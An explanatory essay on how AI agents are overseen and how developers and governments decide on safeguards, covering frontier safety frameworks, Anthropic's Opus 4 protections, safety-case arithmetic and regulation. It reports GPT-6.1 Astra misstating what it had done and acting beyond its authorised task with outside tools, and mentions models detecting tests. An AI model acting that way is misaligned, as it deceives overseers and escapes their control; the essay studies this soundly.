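*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an agent should pause only when it lacks a specific piece of information, confirmation that an earlier step worked, or permission for a serious commitment. The agent then tells the person what is missing. If told to "give Sarah a bonus", for example, it asks which Sarah and how much. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, software that enforced such pauses stopped 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios usable. At 75%, there would still be many needless interruptions.

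Approving a whole plan can replace dozens of separate approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that approving individual actions is already under strain, and it lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They clearly read the plans, but they probably reject many of them because they want a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger. A plan also can't show what the agent will do when something unexpected happens, so the agent should ask again before it departs from the plan in a way that is hard to undo.

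The reviewer also has to be able to act. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, concludes that overseers need to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to step in before the damage is done. A reviewer who doesn't meet these conditions mainly serves to take the blame. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people stop expecting failures.

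Planted errors can partly counter that complacency. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some people who work with AI agents said that a visible failure made them start checking properly again. Reviewers have a reason to keep reading if they know that some requests are tests and are told when they miss one. Anthropic's experiment shows how to plant errors safely, by changing only the text of the prompt so that approving it does nothing.

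A firm can also use planted errors to measure whether a new checkpoint is making the others worse. It could send the extra requests to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and compare how many planted errors each half catches among the old requests. If the extra requests cut the share caught from 80% to 60%, about 80 planted errors in each half would usually be enough to show it. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 in each half, so a small firm could miss a modest decline. It can still compare each reviewer's early and late catches, and hand the work to someone else before the late catches become too rare to justify the reviewer's time.

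## How do developers and governments choose, and when do they wait for evidence?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models mostly use thresholds to decide how to guard against catastrophes. If a model reaches a certain level of capability, the company must apply certain safeguards. Governments have so far mostly required companies to publish and follow such rules, though some economists and developers want regulators to decide when a model is ready.

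### Capability thresholds

By 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a good framework as one in which the company picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, and a measurable sign that its safeguards work. If the danger measure passes a set level, the safeguard measure must pass its own set level too. If the company can't meet that requirement, it should pause development or deployment.

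Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use such a weapon. Models well below the threshold get a baseline called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which includes training them to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which, as Fortune (2026) describes it, covers models that can find and exploit unknown security flaws on their own.

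A company that uses a threshold can choose safeguards without stating the probability of a catastrophe. However, tests often can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a framework also needs a rule for doubtful cases.

### Claude Opus 4

Under Anthropic's rule, a model needs the stronger safeguards if it has reached the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is far enough below. Anthropic applied this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but it used them because it couldn't rule out the need. Claude Sonnet 4, which improved less,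 did not come near the threshold.

Anthropic therefore accepted the risk of protecting the model more than necessary. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, the company paid for extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions unnecessarily. It limited these drawbacks by aiming the new filters at a narrow class of requests, at first only those about biological weapons, and by offering exemptions to vetted organisations. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them, whereas nobody can take back help with a weapon once it has been given.

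Suppose protections cost $5 million a month, and a dangerous model without them would do an average of $500 million of harm a month. If the protections prevent all of this harm, the cost-loss rule favours them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A company that waited for proof of danger would be using a threshold near 100%. Some of the cost of Anthropic's actual protections was also an investment, because the company wanted to practise running them before it had to rely on them.

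The phrase "could not rule out" is the weak point, because it fits a 2% chance as well as a 40% chance. Safeguards as narrow as these are probably worth having at either figure, but the difference could determine whether much broader ones, such as Fable 5's original biology filter, are worth having.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI used similar reasoning in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. With new requirements in place, it restarted a large training run on 28 August but kept some smaller ones on hold. By September it was treating Astra as a Critical model and planning to release it with stronger safeguards.

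On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a version planned for October, because of the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, says the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

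Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised task and avoiding "laziness", in which the model gives up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up but more likely to exceed its authorised task. By shelving the model entirely, OpenAI again accepted over-provision. Customers lost all the useful work the model would have done, and the company lost a product launch just before its developer conference.

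The loss was smaller than it sounds, though, because customers still had the previous model. If the old model were worth $100 million a month to them and the new one $110 million, withholding the new one would cost them $10 million a month until a better replacement arrived. If they had no other model, withholding it would cost them the full $110 million a month. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the wait was short.

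Shelving a model also leaves some risks in place. Jain said that OpenAI's bar is particularly high for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Yet many of the known incidents with its agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, involved internal models. A strict release standard can't prevent damage a model does before anyone considers releasing it.

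### Who decides

Both companies were cautious in these cases, but an outsider could not have relied on them to be. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in AI and in older high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score 54%.

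None of the twelve companies scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. In most frameworks, companies say only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", and don't make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

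Several companies also judge their risk relative to competitors. If one company weakens its safeguards, this practice can let the others do the same without having to say that they now consider catastrophes more acceptable.

Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in the documents, and a company may do better or worse in practice. Some flexibility is also reasonable when nobody knows which safeguards will work next year. But the discretion that let OpenAI shelve a model that narrowly missed its standard would also let a company release such a model. Stating how large a miss is acceptable would at least make a decision to release visible.

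### Turning a safeguard test into a risk

A company that states how much risk it will tolerate still has to show that it stays within that limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this for an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this example, the claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more expected harm than a threshold T, measured for example in deaths per year.

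The developer first measures how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a team of testers tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The result is a curve that relates the time a tester spends to the number of requests fulfilled. If the developer also bans suspicious accounts, a separate test estimates how much time an attacker loses to a ban, and the developer adds this to the total.

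An uplift model then converts the effort into risk. Its inputs are estimates of how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying and their chance of success after a given time. The developer calculates the risk without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with a protected one. In this invented example, 1,000 people try each year, and getting past the safeguards takes nine months.

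| Time a person will spend | People | Chance of success, no assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 900 | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 1 year | 90 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 3 years | 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.019 | 0.230 | 0.049 |

The uplift is the number of successes a year that the assistant adds compared with a world without it, which is 0.211 without safeguards and 0.030 with them. If each success would kill 100 people, the assistant adds about 21 expected deaths a year without safeguards and three with them. If T is five deaths a year, the developer may release only the protected version.

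Testing continues after release because somebody may find and share an easier way around the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes the threshold, T. They allow a month for this, as an arbitrary stand-in for the developer's real reaction time. In their example, a year in which the safeguards fail completely for one month adds about 4.5 expected deaths, which is within the threshold. If the repair takes two months, the total is about six, so reacting quickly also limits the expected harm.

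In the example, all of the remaining uplift comes from the ten people willing to spend three years. If there are actually 20 of them, the protected assistant adds six expected deaths a year and fails the test. Nobody can count such people, so Clymer and colleagues rely partly on surveys of experts to estimate their number. Their argument also assumes that the testers are at least as able as the attackers, who are novices with little money, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The number of determined attackers is probably the least reliable part of the calculation, and the measurement of effort is probably the most reliable.

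### The ratio inside a threshold

The threshold T implies how much a death counts against the assistant's benefits, even though it looks like a pure safety standard. Suppose the assistant is worth $1 billion a year to its users and would add slightly more than five expected deaths. A developer that withholds it gives up $1 billion to avoid about five deaths, so it values each at about $200 million or more, 20 times the figure US agencies use. If the assistant were worth only $50 million a year, the same threshold would imply about $10 million per death, which matches the agencies' figure.

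A fixed threshold thus implies a different cost ratio for each product. There may be good reasons to pay more than $10 million, for instance because 100 deaths in one attack do more damage to a society than 100 deaths in separate accidents. But a developer that calculates the implied figure can check whether it agrees with that figure.

Capability thresholds also hide a ratio between the cost of safeguards and the loss they would prevent. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $20 million a year and would prevent a $10 billion loss. The safeguards are worth having once the chance of the loss exceeds 0.2% a year. A company that doesn't require them until models are so capable that the chance is 2% is acting as if the loss were only $1 billion. Working out the ratio requires an estimate of how the chance of a catastrophe rises with the test score, which companies can avoid making when they use thresholds.

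### When a test is worth the delay

A developer that doubts whether a model is safe can also wait for more evidence. Waiting is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision and would, on average, prevent losses greater than the cost of the test and the delay.

Suppose releasing a model would earn $30 million but would also do $200 million of damage if the model is dangerous. A perfectly accurate test costs $5 million, including the cost of delay. After the test, the developer releases the model if it is safe and withholds it if it isn't. The table shows the average result of each choice, in millions of dollars.

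| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Withhold | Test first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 28.0 | 0 | 24.7 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 0 | 22.0 |
| 50% | −70.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 95% | −160.0 | 0 | −3.5 |

Testing is the best choice when the chance that the model is dangerous is between about 3% and 83%. Below that range the developer should release the model without testing, and above it the developer should withhold the model, because the test is too unlikely to change the decision to justify its cost. Testing also wastes money at any probability if the board will release the model whatever the result.

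Real tests miss some dangerous models. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a test that catches 60% of dangerous models saves $10.2 million on average, so it is still worth the $5 million cost of waiting. A test that catches only 20%, perhaps because the model detects that it is being tested, saves $3.4 million on average and isn't worth the wait.

Anthropic avoided most of the delay with Opus 4 by releasing it with temporary safeguards while it continued testing. This works when a safeguard covers the danger. OpenAI had no filter that would make GPT-6.1 Astra honest, so it could not do the same.

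### Why a tax can fail

Some dangers appear only when people use a system, so testing for them may require a limited release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines how a regulator should handle this when developers expect less harm than society does.

Economists' usual remedy for harm to outsiders is a tax equal to the damage. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, making the developer pay for the actual damage leads it to make the best decision. Suppose instead that they disagree about a system worth $100 to each user. The regulator expects it to do $120 of harm to others per user, and the developer expects $60. The developer expects to make $40 per user after paying for the damage, so it releases a system that the regulator expects to do more harm than good.

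The regulator could charge its own estimate of $120 in advance. This would stop an immediate full release, but the developer might still run a trial in the hope of good news, and an optimist expects good news too often. In the model, the chance that a trial with n users reveals the harm is (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer and α is below 1. The best number of users is

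κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of κ. N is the whole population, and Λ compares the expected future gain from learning, per person, with the expected loss today on each user in the trial. With κ at 1 million, N at 100 million and α at 0.5, a regulator whose Λ is 0.01 wants 250,000 users. A developer whose optimism raises its Λ to 0.016 wants 640,000.

A tax that also corrected for the developer's optimism would solve this, but the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. If the regulator asked, every developer would have a reason to claim to be worried, because optimists would pay a higher tax.

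Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a rule in two stages. The regulator first either permits full release or limits the system to a trial. After a trial, it either permits wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Since the regulator sets the size of the trial and makes the final decision using its own estimates, it doesn't need to know the developer's estimates. In the model, this rule achieves the best possible outcome.

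"Best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs, so the result doesn't help if those beliefs are wrong. The trial must also be reversible. If a release can't be undone, learning about it has no value in the model, and the best trial has no users. A trial with 250,000 people may reveal that a chatbot manipulates its users, but it would probably miss a danger that depends on one user in 100 million. The case against taxes isn't settled, since Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Gans in which a tax set in advance achieves the best outcome.

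The idea has precedents. More than 50 financial regulators let firms try products on a limited number of customers. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary trial of the same kind.

### A waiting period of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to make companies wait before they use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including this speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the wait would last 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. A qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

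Guerreiro and colleagues would restrict the number of users, while Amodei would restrict what the company itself does with the model. Under the two-stage rule, the company cannot release the model more widely until the regulator has seen the results and approved. Under Amodei's speed limit, the company may go ahead after 60 to 90 days unless the agency objects, although a separate principle would let regulators block models that pose an unacceptable risk. The wait is valuable only if evaluators can learn enough in that time to object, and Anthropic found with Opus 4 that tests take longer as a model approaches a threshold.

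Critics disagree about which error would be worse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who thinks that the plan depends too heavily on an unsupervised regulator and that large companies would write the rules to keep rivals out. Others doubt that competitors would slow down. Freedom Bunker also reports Amodei's own estimate that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months.

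If a new generation of models takes six months to develop and each wait stops all progress for two to three months, a six-month lead over a rival that doesn't wait would be gone after two or three generations. The lead would actually shrink more slowly, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait, and Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports to slow China down. But the example shows why the wait can't be much longer unless rivals accept one too.

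Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts think the slowdown Dario Amodei proposes would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build such AI first, because its benefits are large, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei gives no reason to believe companies can build it safely. He also doubts that audits would constrain a company determined to evade them.

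The value of waiting depends on the answer to that last question. If development is usually safe and tests can identify the exceptions, a few months may be enough. If nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, a test can confirm the danger, but waiting 90 days won't remove it.

### What the law requires

Courts have long had a rule for deciding whether someone took enough care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand considered the case of a barge that had broken loose, and wrote that a person is negligent if

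B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. This is the cost-loss rule with one important change, because L includes harm to other people. A firm that went without the earlier $50,000 safeguard against a 2% chance of a $5 million loss would be negligent even if its customers bore the whole loss.

The formula needs the same uncertain inputs as the cost-loss rule, and a court has to estimate P after the accident, when it is easy to think anyone should have foreseen it. With AI agents, the court must also find a responsible person. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out that nobody can sue an AI system and that the system's independence can hide the link between a person's general instruction and the harm. They propose that courts examine the system's safeguards as evidence of how much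 care its makers took.

The newer laws on frontier AI contain no such formula. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, each company must also set its own acceptable level of risk and not proceed above it.

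California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for one. New York's legislature went further in June 2025 and passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to SB 53. Amodei describes both as transparency laws and wants binding technical tests like those for aircraft.

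Companies can keep their internal rules separate from their legal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, applies according to how much computing power went into a model. The company's Preparedness Framework doesn't use those legal computing thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has promised only to "consider" a pause can hardly break its promise, so the law may encourage companies to write vague frameworks. The fine is also small enough that if a safeguard costs $20 million a year, a company could save money by dropping it, even after paying several fines. A company with enough money to pay for the full damage would have more to fear from a negligence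 claim.
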